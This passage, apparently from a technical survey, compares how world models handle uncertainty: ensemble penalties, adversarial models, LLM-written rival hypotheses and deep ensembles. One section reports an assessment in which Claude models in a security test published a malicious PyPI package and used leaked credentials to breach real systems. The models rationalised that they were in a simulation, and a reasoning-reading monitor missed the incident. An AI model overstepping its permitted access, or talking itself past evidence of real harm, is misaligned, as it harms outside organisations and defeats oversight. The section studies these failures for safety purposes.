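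In place of *u*, their program uses an ensemble. Each network predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. MOPO's penalty therefore doesn't compare the networks' predictions, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods like MOPO as typically based on disagreement within the ensemble. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls MOPO's penalty "max aleatory", a reference to chance variation. If A and B each predicted a stopping distance to within a centimetre, the penalty would be based on that centimetre, even though their predictions are 1.2 m apart. It would protect the robot only if the networks happened to predict more scatter on unfamiliar floors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the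 measure has no theoretical guarantee, but found it accurate enough to work well.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, do measure disagreement. They train four networks *f*₁ to *f*₄ from different starting weights and compute

disc(*s*, *a*) = max over *i*, *j* of ‖*f*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *f*ⱼ(*s*, *a*)‖

If the discrepancy between the models' predictions exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent enters a "halt" state and receives a very low reward from then on. With A and B in the ensemble, a plan to brake late on a shiny floor would lead to this state. If the ensemble instead held four near-copies of A, the discrepancy would be almost zero and the plan would not trigger the halt state.

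Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over this cut-off because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. That makes sense for a walking robot that might stumble and recover, but less sense for a robot approaching glass it could break.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that their cautious method falls further short of the best possible policy the sooner that policy would enter unknown territory. They show that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a shortfall of about this size. For example, if late braking on shiny floors is in fact safe, an offline method can't learn this from records of matt floors.

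The experiments used simulated bodies that learn to run, hop or walk. Yu and colleagues used records of a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead to train a policy that runs at a 30-degree angle. The best recorded run scored 2,312 on the new task. MOPO scored 2,531, and the same method without the penalty scored 14. The penalty made less difference when the task was to make a two-legged "cheetah" jump after training on records of running. MOPO scored 4,017 and the version without the penalty scored 2,971, both well above the best recorded run's 1,809.

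Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with a planner that treats its model as fully accurate. This planner did surprisingly well at first, often matching the best methods that use no model, but on three of the four bodies its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. MOReL improved steadily, and its predicted returns never exceeded the real ones by much.

### Altering the model against the policy: RAMBO and ARMOR

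An ensemble can reveal only disagreements that its training happens to produce. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, instead alter the model deliberately so that the current policy does badly. They want the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over *T* of *V*(π, *T*)]

where *V*(π, *T*) is the return of π in the model *T*. The minimum covers every model whose predictions for the recorded situations and actions stay close to those of the best-fitting model. Elsewhere the models can predict anything.

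Finding the worst such model exactly is impractical, so the program, RAMBO, approaches it in small steps.

1. Fit an ensemble of networks to the records.
2. Start from recorded situations and simulate the current policy for two or five steps.
3. Adjust the policy to raise its return.
4. Adjust the networks to lower that return while still predicting the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 2,000 times in all.

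In step 4, the program minimises

λ*V*(π, *T*) − (average log-probability that *T* gives to the records)

It does this by making worse-than-expected outcomes more probable in the simulation. When λ is small, the second term dominates where there are records and the first dominates elsewhere.

Data from the robot's 200 stops would keep the predicted stopping distance on matt floors near 0.3 m. With no data from shiny floors, the predicted distance there would grow until the policy began to brake earlier. The program could therefore arrive at something like B without anyone having thought of grip, as long as the network's inputs include shine. But no data would stop the predicted distance from growing past 1.5 m, so in practice λ and the amount of training set the limit. Rigter and colleagues found that too large a λ can make training unstable and the estimated returns extremely negative, while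 too small a λ has no effect.

Introducing the pessimism gradually seems to help. In a toy problem with several separate ranges of recorded actions, RAMBO's estimates were too optimistic at first, which let the policy move between the ranges before the estimates fell. COMBO, which is pessimistic from the start, sometimes got stuck in a poorer range. RAMBO's average reward was 1.49, and COMBO's was 1.41.

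#### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Many organisations that might use such an agent already have a working controller and mainly want to avoid replacing it with something worse. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the objective. Their method, ARMOR, looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over *M* of (*J*(π, *M*) − *J*(π_ref, *M*))]

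Here *J* is the return, π_ref is the existing reference policy, and *M* ranges over a version space of models whose error on the records is within α of the lowest.

If that version space contains the true model, the new policy is never worse than the reference. The reference's advantage over itself is zero in every model, so the best worst-case advantage is at least zero. The new policy's advantage in the true model is therefore also at least zero. The proof doesn't require the records to cover what the reference does.

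Suppose the robot's existing controller brakes 3 m before any door. Braking at 0.8 m saves a little time under A, but under B it breaks the glass and the existing controller doesn't, so the robot keeps its old braking point. Model C, in which the brakes fail today, has less influence than it would in ordinary worst-case planning, which would send the robot on a longer route with no door. ARMOR has no reason to switch to that route, because under A it is slower than the existing controller. A contrived rival model in which the brakes fail only when the robot uses them late would still rule out late braking.

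Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets, using near-expert reference policies that took actions missing from the data. ARMOR's policy was no worse than the reference on any of them, within the margin of error, and clearly better on five. The guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, so if the reference hits doors, ARMOR's policy may too. The guarantee can also fail if the search for the worst model stops too soon, a limitation Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge.

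### Scores on the same benchmark

All four methods have been tested on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The table averages the published scores for three simulated bodies. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "replay" data come from everything that policy did while learning, and "expert" data come from a mixture of mediocre and expert runs. ATAC, included for comparison, also trains against a worst case but has no world model.

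| Method | How it handles uncertainty | Medium | Replay | Expert | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalty for predicted scatter | 39.1 | 58.9 | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| MOReL | Halt where the ensemble disagrees | 71.8 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| RAMBO | Model altered against the policy | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| ARMOR | Model altered in favour of the reference | 82.1 | 77.7 | 103.0 | 87.6 |
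| ATAC | Worst case without a world model | 76.2 | 81.0 | 107.0 | 88.0 |

The two methods that alter the model score higher than the two that use ensemble penalties, but not by enough to settle which idea is better. The scores come from different papers, and the methods also differ in how they train the policy. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings of RAMBO on each dataset and reported the one that did best in the real environment. They describe this as common practice, but an agent that can't test its plans couldn't do it. Choosing the setting from the training results alone lowered RAMBO's total on 12 datasets from 826 to 786, close to MOReL's 773.

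Switching off the deliberate search for bad outcomes lowered the total score to 694, so the search accounts for about a sixth of it. But on four of the 12 datasets, the setting without the search scored best of the three.

On six maze tasks with a maximum total score of 600, MOPO and MOReL scored 0 and RAMBO scored 67, while the best method without a world model scored 378. Rigter and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion that agents trained inside models may be too aggressive and run into walls, which is close to the failure these methods are meant to prevent. The benchmark reports average reward in simulation, so it doesn't directly measure how often a physical robot would crash.

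### What the penalty really corrects

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned world model with the exact rules of the simulation, which removed all uncertainty and so reduced the uncertainty penalties to zero. The policies failed completely on most tasks, although they should have improved if model errors were the only problem.

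Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short simulations. Errors build up over a long simulation, so most of these methods run the model for only a few steps from a recorded situation. To account for what happens later, they learn an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward, and update it towards

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *a*′ is the policy's next action and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Some situations can be reached on the last simulated step but never earlier. They serve as *s*′ in this formula but never as *s*, so their own values stay uncorrected. The policy then favours whichever of them happen to have the highest estimates, and the overestimates spread backwards to everything that leads there.

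Suppose the robot's program simulates five steps at a time, and the shiny floor begins exactly five steps from the nearest recorded situation. The simulated robot can reach the shiny floor, but the simulation ends before it does anything there. Even a perfect model, which would predict a stopping distance of 1.5 m, wouldn't help, because the program never simulates braking on that floor.

The sizes of the value estimates support this explanation. On one walking task, the estimates grew exponentially during training. Reward errors could have caused this only if the model's rewards had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. In a simple test environment, correcting only the values of these edge situations fixed the problem. Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties work mainly by holding down these values, and that the penalties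 will fail as world models improve. Their method lowers the value estimates directly and still works with an exact model.

If they are right, good benchmark scores are weak evidence that an ensemble's disagreement protects an agent from errors in its model. The argument applies most clearly to MOPO. MOReL trains its policy by a different method, and the decline of Kidambi and colleagues' unguarded planner looks more like the ordinary result of exploiting model errors. ARMOR simulates whole episodes, so it should have few situations of this kind, as should a robot that simulates its entire braking manoeuvre before it acts.

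Rigter and colleagues also found that RAMBO kept five sixths of its score with the search for bad outcomes switched off, even though it then has no protection against either problem and simulates at most five steps. RAMBO starts by imitating the recorded behaviour, which may keep it away from the edge, so the size of the problem probably depends on details like these.

### Seeking disagreement in order to learn

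An agent that can collect more data has a reason to seek situations where its models disagree. In 2019 Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed rewarding an agent for reaching such situations, and in 2020 Sekar and colleagues' Plan2Explore applied the idea inside a world model, so that the agent could plan how to reach them. This reverses the sign of MOPO's uncertainty penalty, so the agent gains reward for uncertainty instead of losing it.

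Rewarding disagreement between models works better than rewarding surprise when outcomes are partly random. If the robot's stopping point varies at random by a centimetre, its predictions will always be slightly wrong, and an agent rewarded for prediction errors could go on braking on the same floor forever. Models trained on enough stops will predict the same average and the same amount of scatter, so an agent rewarded for disagreement will move on.

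In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 such signals. They let each agent explore without a task, then tested whether its world model was good enough to train a policy for a task it had never practised. On 25 movement tasks, disagreement was among the best signals, and many of the agents did as well as ones trained on the task. In Craftax, a gathering and crafting game that the agents saw as images, a simple reward for prediction errors did better than more elaborate signals, but the best agent scored only 51% as much as one trained on the task.

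Whether an agent should seek or avoid disagreement depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether the agent can learn from it. On an open stretch of shiny floor, A predicts that the robot will stop in 0.3 m and B predicts 1.5 m, but neither predicts a collision, so it is worth testing a stop to see which is right. At the door, the same two predictions differ on whether the glass breaks, so the robot should brake early. An agent therefore needs to measure disagreement about what will happen separately from disagreement about whether it will be harmful, rather than combine them in a single number such as *u* or disc.

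### How hard it is to confuse a world model

A different measure of uncertainty is how much a model would have to change before another policy looked better. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, start with a trained model *M*, the policy π* that is best in it and a worse policy π_sub. They then look for the closest model *M̃* in which π_sub beats π*:

minimise KL(*M*, *M̃*) subject to *V*(π*, *M̃*) < *V*(π_sub, *M̃*)

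KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions along the trajectories π* takes. If it is small, an agent that only ever follows π* can hardly tell which model is right. Solving this problem exactly is very hard in general, so the method is to change the network gradually, increasing the pressure to reverse the ranking for as long as π* still wins.

One test of the method used a small simulated maze with a U-shaped path. The best policy went round a wall, and the other tried to go straight through it. The search produced models in which the wall had an opening and almost everything else stayed the same. It took 165 steps to do this when the original model had been trained for 100 passes through the data. With a model trained for 500 passes, it took 1,506 steps and had to move much further from the original.

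Radji and Maillard take this as a sign that resistance to confusion measures uncertainty. However, all their models learned from the same 50,000 recorded moves, so the models that were harder to confuse had more training but no more evidence. Training model A for longer on the same 200 stops might also make it harder to confuse, but we would learn nothing about shiny floors. The measure also compares a rival with the trained model rather than with the data, and only along the route of π*. A sufficiently flexible network could open the wall somewhere else without increasing the measured difference. Some of the resistance presumably arises because it is hard to change one part of a small network's predictions without disturbing the rest.

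### SDI: comparing imagined actions within one model

Training several large world models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers try to get a useful warning from a single model. Tran and Yu (2026) do this in *Second Thoughts* with "sibling disagreement in imagination" (SDI). Their method is for agents with a learned policy, which acts quickly, and a planner, which searches for better actions. SDI determines when the planner should overrule the policy while the agent collects training data.

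The world model in SDI is random, so it gives slightly different results each time it simulates the same actions. Once the planner has chosen a plan, the program simulates the plan four more times and the policy's own actions four times. It accepts the plan only if

(average return of the plan) − (average return of the policy's actions) > 2*s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the returns from the policy's actions. The fresh simulations matter because the planner picked its plan partly for lucky results in the earlier ones. This removes the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from chance in the simulations, but not the part that comes from errors in the model.

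SDI also uses the comparison to explore. Early in training, it simulates five different sequences of actions, the "siblings", and divides the spread of their average returns by *s*. The agent gets a bonus where this ratio is high, meaning the choice of action matters more than chance. Unlike Plan2Explore, which looks for any disagreement about what will happen next, SDI looks for differences that affect the task.

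On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained with SDI succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the best of five other methods and 5% for Plan2Explore. On three tasks that need precise movements, success averaged 53% with the acceptance rule and 32% when the agent always followed the planner.

Tran and Yu also restarted the simulation from 1,800 saved situations and counted failures. The policy alone failed in 1,054 of them. Planning succeeded in 44 of these with the acceptance rule and in 25 without it. The policy alone succeeded in the other 746, but planning failed in 13 of these with the rule and in 31 without it. The rule therefore helped in both groups, though planning with it prevented only about 4% of the policy's failures. The rule's margin is at best a rough guide to how good a plan is. Even among the tenth of plans with the largest margins, only 42% did better than the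 policy's own action.

Repeated simulations from one model can't reveal an error that they all share, as Tran and Yu acknowledge. If a robot had only model A, every simulation of late braking on the shiny floor would show it stopping within about 0.3 m. The spread *s* would be tiny, so the time saved would easily exceed 2*s* and SDI would approve the plan.

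## Language models that write rival hypotheses

Altering a network's weights can turn model A into something like model B only if the network has an input for shine. A language model can suggest grip as a cause straight away, because people have written a great deal about polished floors. It can also write the suggestion as a program. On the same 0-to-1 scale for shine as before, the robot's two main models take a line of Python each:

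- **Model A:** `distance = 0.3 * speed**2`
- **Model B:** `distance = 0.3 * speed**2 * (1 + 4 * shine)`

A computer can run both programs on the 200 recorded stops almost instantly and confirm that both fit. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program independently of the language model that wrote it. They can't do this when a language model only predicts that the robot will stop in time.

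### WorldCoder: looking for a hopeful program

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that learns simple games by writing their rules as a Python program. The agent receives each situation as a list of objects with properties, such as a door's position and whether it is locked.

1. The agent acts at random for a short time and records what each action did.
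2. GPT-4 sees a random sample of these records and writes a program that predicts the next situation and the reward.
3. A computer runs the program on every record. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 sees the failures and tries to fix the code.
4. The system chooses which draft to repair next, favouring drafts that explain more of the records and have had fewer repairs.
5. The agent accepts a program that explains every record and also contains some sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It plans with this program until a new observation contradicts it, then goes back to step 3.

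In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent had a working program after 50 actions, at a cost of about $15. GPT-4 probably knew the game already, but the agent also learned a version with added teleporters. A language model that chose each move directly solved only 15% of the basic levels.

The second condition in step 5 makes this a deliberate search for an optimistic program, rather than a cautious one, among those that fit. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never earned a reward. Many programs fit its records, and the condition favours one that makes success possible, perhaps by rewarding the agent for touching the key. The agent then tries touching the key, and learns something even if no reward comes. On the harder games in a set of grid games, an agent starting from scratch succeeded only with this condition.

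Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within *D* × (*K* + 1) actions. *D* is the largest number of steps needed to get from one situation to another. *K* is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some program explains all the others but not that one. With a *D* of 20 and a *K* of 10, the limit is 220 actions. The limit holds because each plan that fails to reach the goal produces an observation that the current program can't explain, and this can happen at most *K* times. The proof assumes that the agent can write the true program.

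A cautious agent could reverse the condition by asking for a program that explains every record but predicts that the intended plan ends in harm. For the robot, B is such a program. But the theorem wouldn't carry over. An agent that acts on a program that wrongly predicts success discovers the error, but a false prediction of harm would stop it from acting, so it wouldn't find out that the program was wrong. The robot would need somewhere safe to test the prediction, such as the open stretch of shiny floor. A language model asked for a program in which the plan fails could also write "if the date is today, the brakes fail", which is a one-line version of model C.

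WorldCoder plans with one program at a time, so it wouldn't detect that A and B disagree. If the robot could meet a deadline only by braking late, WorldCoder's search for a program that predicts success would favour A.

### Models made of many small programs

A single program becomes hard to write as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small ones instead, each covering a single rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Their system combines the programs' predictions by multiplying them:

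*p*(next observation | history) ∝ *p*₁^θ₁ × *p*₂^θ₂ × …

Each *p*ᵢ is one program's prediction, with some noise added so that every outcome has some probability, and θᵢ is its weight. The language model first writes programs to explain a few recorded transitions. The system then fits the weights that make the whole record most probable and drops any program whose weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this whenever new observations arrive.

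The system learned the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a demonstration that lasted less than a minute and scored no points. Its model had more than 4,000 lines of code, and a planner used it to collect the first key. WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that the game doesn't have.

Dropping programs by weight does little to settle the robot's question. Suppose the language model writes "on a shiny floor, the stopping distance is 1.5 m". None of the 200 recorded stops was on a shiny floor, so the program gives every outcome there the same probability, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change the prediction. The records are equally probable whatever the program's weight, so fitting gives no reason to keep or drop it. The language model would also be unlikely to write this program unless someone asked it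 what might happen on floors the robot has never crossed, because its task is to explain transitions that happened.

#### Reproducing a situation and judging what is possible

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) applies a similar method, OneLife, to a survival game with random events, where the agent learns from a single life. Each rule has a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect that predicts only the properties it changes. OneLife compares the situation before and after every action, prompts a language model for a rule to explain each change, and then fits the rules' weights. Each observation changes only the weights of the rules that applied to it.

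Khan and colleagues measured how closely a model's predicted next situation matched the real one by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. They also measured how often the model gave the real next situation the highest probability among 7 to 11 candidates. The false candidates broke the game's rules, for instance by letting the player make a stone pickaxe without the materials.

| Method | Edits needed (lower is better) | Real outcome ranked first |
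|---|---|---|
| Random model | 121.5 | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 27.2 | 0.0% |
| OneLife's rules, PoE-World's weighting | 10.6 | 10.8% |
| OneLife's rules, no fitted weights | 8.5 | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 8.8 | 18.7% |

PoE-World's weight-fitting method cut the number of edits more than tenfold compared with a random model, but it ranked the real outcome first only about 2 percentage points more often. Most of a situation stays the same from one step to the next, so a model can score well on edits without capturing which changes the rules allow. OneLife ranked the real outcome first less than a fifth of the time. It chose the better of two plans in all three planning tests, although the plans were very different, such as mining stone with and without a pickaxe.

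Piriyakulkij and colleagues report a similar mismatch. When they added rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, the planner's successes rose from 2 in 9 attempts to 5 in 9, but the accuracy of the model's next predictions rose only from 30% to 31%. Checking rivals against a record mostly tests whether they reproduce it, and these results suggest that a rival can pass such a check and still be a poor guide to what could happen next.

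#### Hypotheses in words

Many suspicions are easier to put in words than in code, but a computer can't run a sentence against the record. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, have language models judge the evidence instead. Their system designs image classifiers and keeps a list of competing hypotheses about what makes a design work. Each hypothesis starts with a confidence *c* of 0.5. After an experiment, *c* changes to

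*c* + η*w*(1 − *c*) if the result supports the hypothesis, or *c* − η*w**c* if it contradicts it

where *w* is the strength of the evidence and η sets the speed of learning.

This works for choosing which design ideas to try, but it would mislead the robot. Each hypothesis has its own score, and a result can raise the scores of several incompatible hypotheses at once. If every stop on a matt floor counted as support, with η*w* at 0.1, A, B and C would all score above 99% after 40 stops, whereas Bayes' rule would leave the odds between them unchanged. A system that keeps hypotheses in words therefore needs to record which hypotheses each result favours over the others.

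### MLIP Detective: predicting the failure first

A language model that both suggests a failure and judges the evidence can easily treat any odd result as the failure it suggested. Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *MLIP Detective*, try to prevent this in a system that looks for errors in interatomic potentials, which are networks that replace much slower quantum calculations by predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them.

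The system starts from the network's results on an existing benchmark. A language model called the Detective Agent suggests several ways the network might fail elsewhere and picks the most serious. Before gathering new evidence, it must predict in writing which physical checks the network will fail. It then sends Probe Agents to run the same tests on the network and on several separately trained ones. At least one test must measure whether the failure would matter in practice.

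The Detective Agent can reject a suspected failure or escalate it to a human expert, but it cannot confirm one. Breaking an exact physical law counts as decisive evidence. Disagreement between the networks only raises suspicion, since it doesn't show which of them is wrong. If every network behaves oddly in the same way, the agent is instructed to suspect the test.

In one run, the agent noticed that a network called MACE-MPA-0 made large errors for oxygen on nickel and cobalt, and suspected that the training data mixed energies from two incompatible kinds of calculation. It predicted that the same error would appear with six metals it hadn't yet tested, and with fluorine but not sulphur. The error appeared in 27 of the 40 combinations where the agent expected it might occur and in none of the other 72. Researchers had already reported this problem, so the language model might have seen it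 in training, although the run's logs contain no sign that anyone had given it the answer.

An earlier prototype found a failure that the benchmark couldn't show. The benchmark tests a molecule's energy only where it rests on a metal surface, and for carbon monoxide on copper the network was within 0.04 electronvolts of experiment. But as the molecule left the surface, the network predicted an energy barrier of 0.21 electronvolts. Quantum calculations along the same path gave 0.02, and none of the three comparison networks predicted a barrier there. This is the same kind of error as the robot's, since the network was accurate where people had checked it and wrong a short distance away.

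The evidence comes from only a few runs, with no comparison against random search or human experts and no test of which parts of the system matter. Okuno and colleagues also report that the agents rarely suggest kinds of failure that aren't on a list of physical checks people wrote for them. The division of authority suits the inspection of a scientific model, where the main risk is that the agent announces a discovery too readily. It suits a robot trying to reach the door less well, because the main risk there is dismissing a true suspicion, and the Detective Agent can reject a suspicion without asking anyone.

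### Do language models share blind spots?

A language model that lists rival hypotheses may omit some. A second model helps only if it tends to omit different ones. Suppose each of two models omits a hypothesis about grip 10% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both omit it 1% of the time. If the second model omits it in 60% of the cases where the first does, both omit it 6% of the time.

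Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on a leaderboard with more choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

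Using models from different companies doesn't reduce shared errors much. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, a language model that checks another's list of rival hypotheses could approve an incomplete list because it would have left out the same hypotheses.

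Forecasting is closer to what the robot has to do, and the results there are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same events in the same direction. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

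Both studies measure a model's best answer, whereas a safeguard would have each model list several. Two models that both choose A might still both list B. Picking at random is also a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In addition, any mislabelled question makes accurate models look as if they share an error. The studies give good reason to doubt that several language models provide independent opinions, but they don't measure how often all of them would leave out the same possibility.

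Okuno and colleagues' system suggests a partial answer, which is to use physical laws and separately trained networks as checks, because they don't depend on the language model's assumptions. These checks can show that a suspicion is false or reveal an anomaly that prompts a new one, but they can't supply a hypothesis that no one has thought of, which philosophers call an unconceived alternative.

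### When the model has already thought of the rival

An AI may think of the right hypothesis and still act on the wrong one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

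In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. At one point the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's protections suggested it was on the real internet, and that uploading to the real site would be wrong. In the next step it concluded it was probably in a simulation after all.

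Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But the original did comment on most of the results, describing 72% of them as part of the simulation. It seems it could recognise the evidence, but its earlier reasoning and actions made it interpret that evidence differently.

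The simulation hypothesis was also hard to disprove. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. Another Claude model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so no such test could distinguish them. But a replica was unlikely to begin with, because hardly anyone would build one for a security exercise. The second model eventually recognised its mistake and stopped, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the later part of the incident.

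Mythos 5 gave unstable answers when asked for probabilities. It once told Anthropic there was a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite that risk. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time. A guardrail that ignores theories below some minimum probability would be unsafe if the acting model could set those probabilities itself.

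Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about as often as before. A line stating outright that the site was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to access also stopped it in 90% of runs when placed immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when placed three steps earlier.

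None of these experiments tested whether listing rival explanations before acting would have helped. The answers from the separate copies suggest that a fresh copy, without the history of the task, might weigh the rivals better than the model doing the task. LawZero's Scientist AI similarly separates the system that estimates harm from the agent that acts. But the fresh copy would have to see the evidence itself. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in that reasoning that the internet was simulated. And since Mythos 5 often went ahead even after saying that its target might be real, something outside the acting model would probably have to enforce the decision to stop.

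## The case for doing without deliberate rivals

Every safeguard so far depends on producing a good rival, which takes a search, extra training or a language model that suggests the right idea. Simpler methods might give most of the protection. In the exploding bandit, averaging over theories worked about as well as acting on the most alarming one, and SDI improved planning with a single world model. A robot could also slow down on any floor that looks new, without a theory of what might go wrong.

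### Plain deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. Developers train several copies of a network on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. For a numerical prediction, such as a stopping distance, each copy gives an average and a variance. The mean of the variances estimates chance variation, and the variance of the averages estimates epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", although their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

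The copies' predictions differ because training corrects only errors that show up in the data. Suppose each copy predicts a stopping distance of *a* × speed² + *k* × shine. A training step changes *k* in proportion to shine, which was 0 in all 200 stops, so *k* keeps its random starting value. If the starting values typically differ by 1, the predictions for a shiny floor differ by about a metre. If they differ by 0.01, the predictions agree to within a centimetre, although the robot has no more evidence about shiny floors. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a similar result for linear models with more parameters than data points. Predictions from large networks also differ because different starting values lead training into different basins (low regions of the loss), as *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes.

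*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of 23 methods and a plain network on ImageNet photographs. In the first two columns below, 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the average accuracy as the classifier abstains on more and more images.

| Method | Detecting images similar to known classes | Detecting very different images | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
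| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.912 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.927 |

The deep ensemble beat the single network on every measure, but only barely on images that resemble the known classes. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save computation, did worse than the single network. The Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of one trained network's loss much as local ensembles do, detected unfamiliar images as well as the deep ensemble. Löhr and colleagues' credal method, which trains an ensemble to cover the plausible range, detected them best.

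The ImageNet figures may understate what a deep ensemble can do, because the networks started from published weights. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that networks trained further from one shared model tend to settle in the same basin and so lack diversity. When Hofman and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised the score on similar images from 0.872 to 0.901.

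Deep ensembles also came first in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), which tested four methods on ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar images. But the deep ensemble classified only 57.5% of the most heavily corrupted images correctly, and its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind in 2019 and found that deep ensembles consistently beat other methods as the data became less familiar.

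That record comes from large datasets. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 50 random training sets at each of several small sizes. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, training on 50 examples made dropout almost certainly better than a deep ensemble, but training on 200 almost certainly reversed the ranking. On data about the strength of concrete, neither method was clearly better with 200 examples. A developer with only 200 recorded stops couldn't assume that the usual ranking applies.

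A more serious problem for the robot is that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. In *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), an ensemble learned a function that falls with the square of distance, then predicted its values at distances outside the training range. The disagreement among its members was only 9% as large as the ensemble's error. The networks were of a common type that builds functions from straight-line pieces, and outside the training range each one continued its last piece.

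Suppose the robot had trained at speeds up to 1 m/s, where stopping distance is 0.3 × speed². Networks that continue the slope they learned at 1 m/s would all predict about 0.9 m at 2 m/s, but the robot needs 1.2 m. If it braked a metre from the door, it would hit the glass without any warning from the ensemble.

A plain ensemble has one advantage over an aimed search. A search for models in which the robot touches the door leaves out models in which it swerves and knocks over a lamp. An ensemble compares complete predictions, so it might reveal disagreement about the swerve. But it gives a useful warning on the shiny floor only if its models' starting weights happen to produce enough disagreement.

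### When forcing disagreement does harm

Training models to disagree can make them worse at their ordinary task. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four ways to encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, increasing the pressure to disagree lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 71.1%, then to 70.2%.

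The explanation starts from a simple identity:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members − diversity

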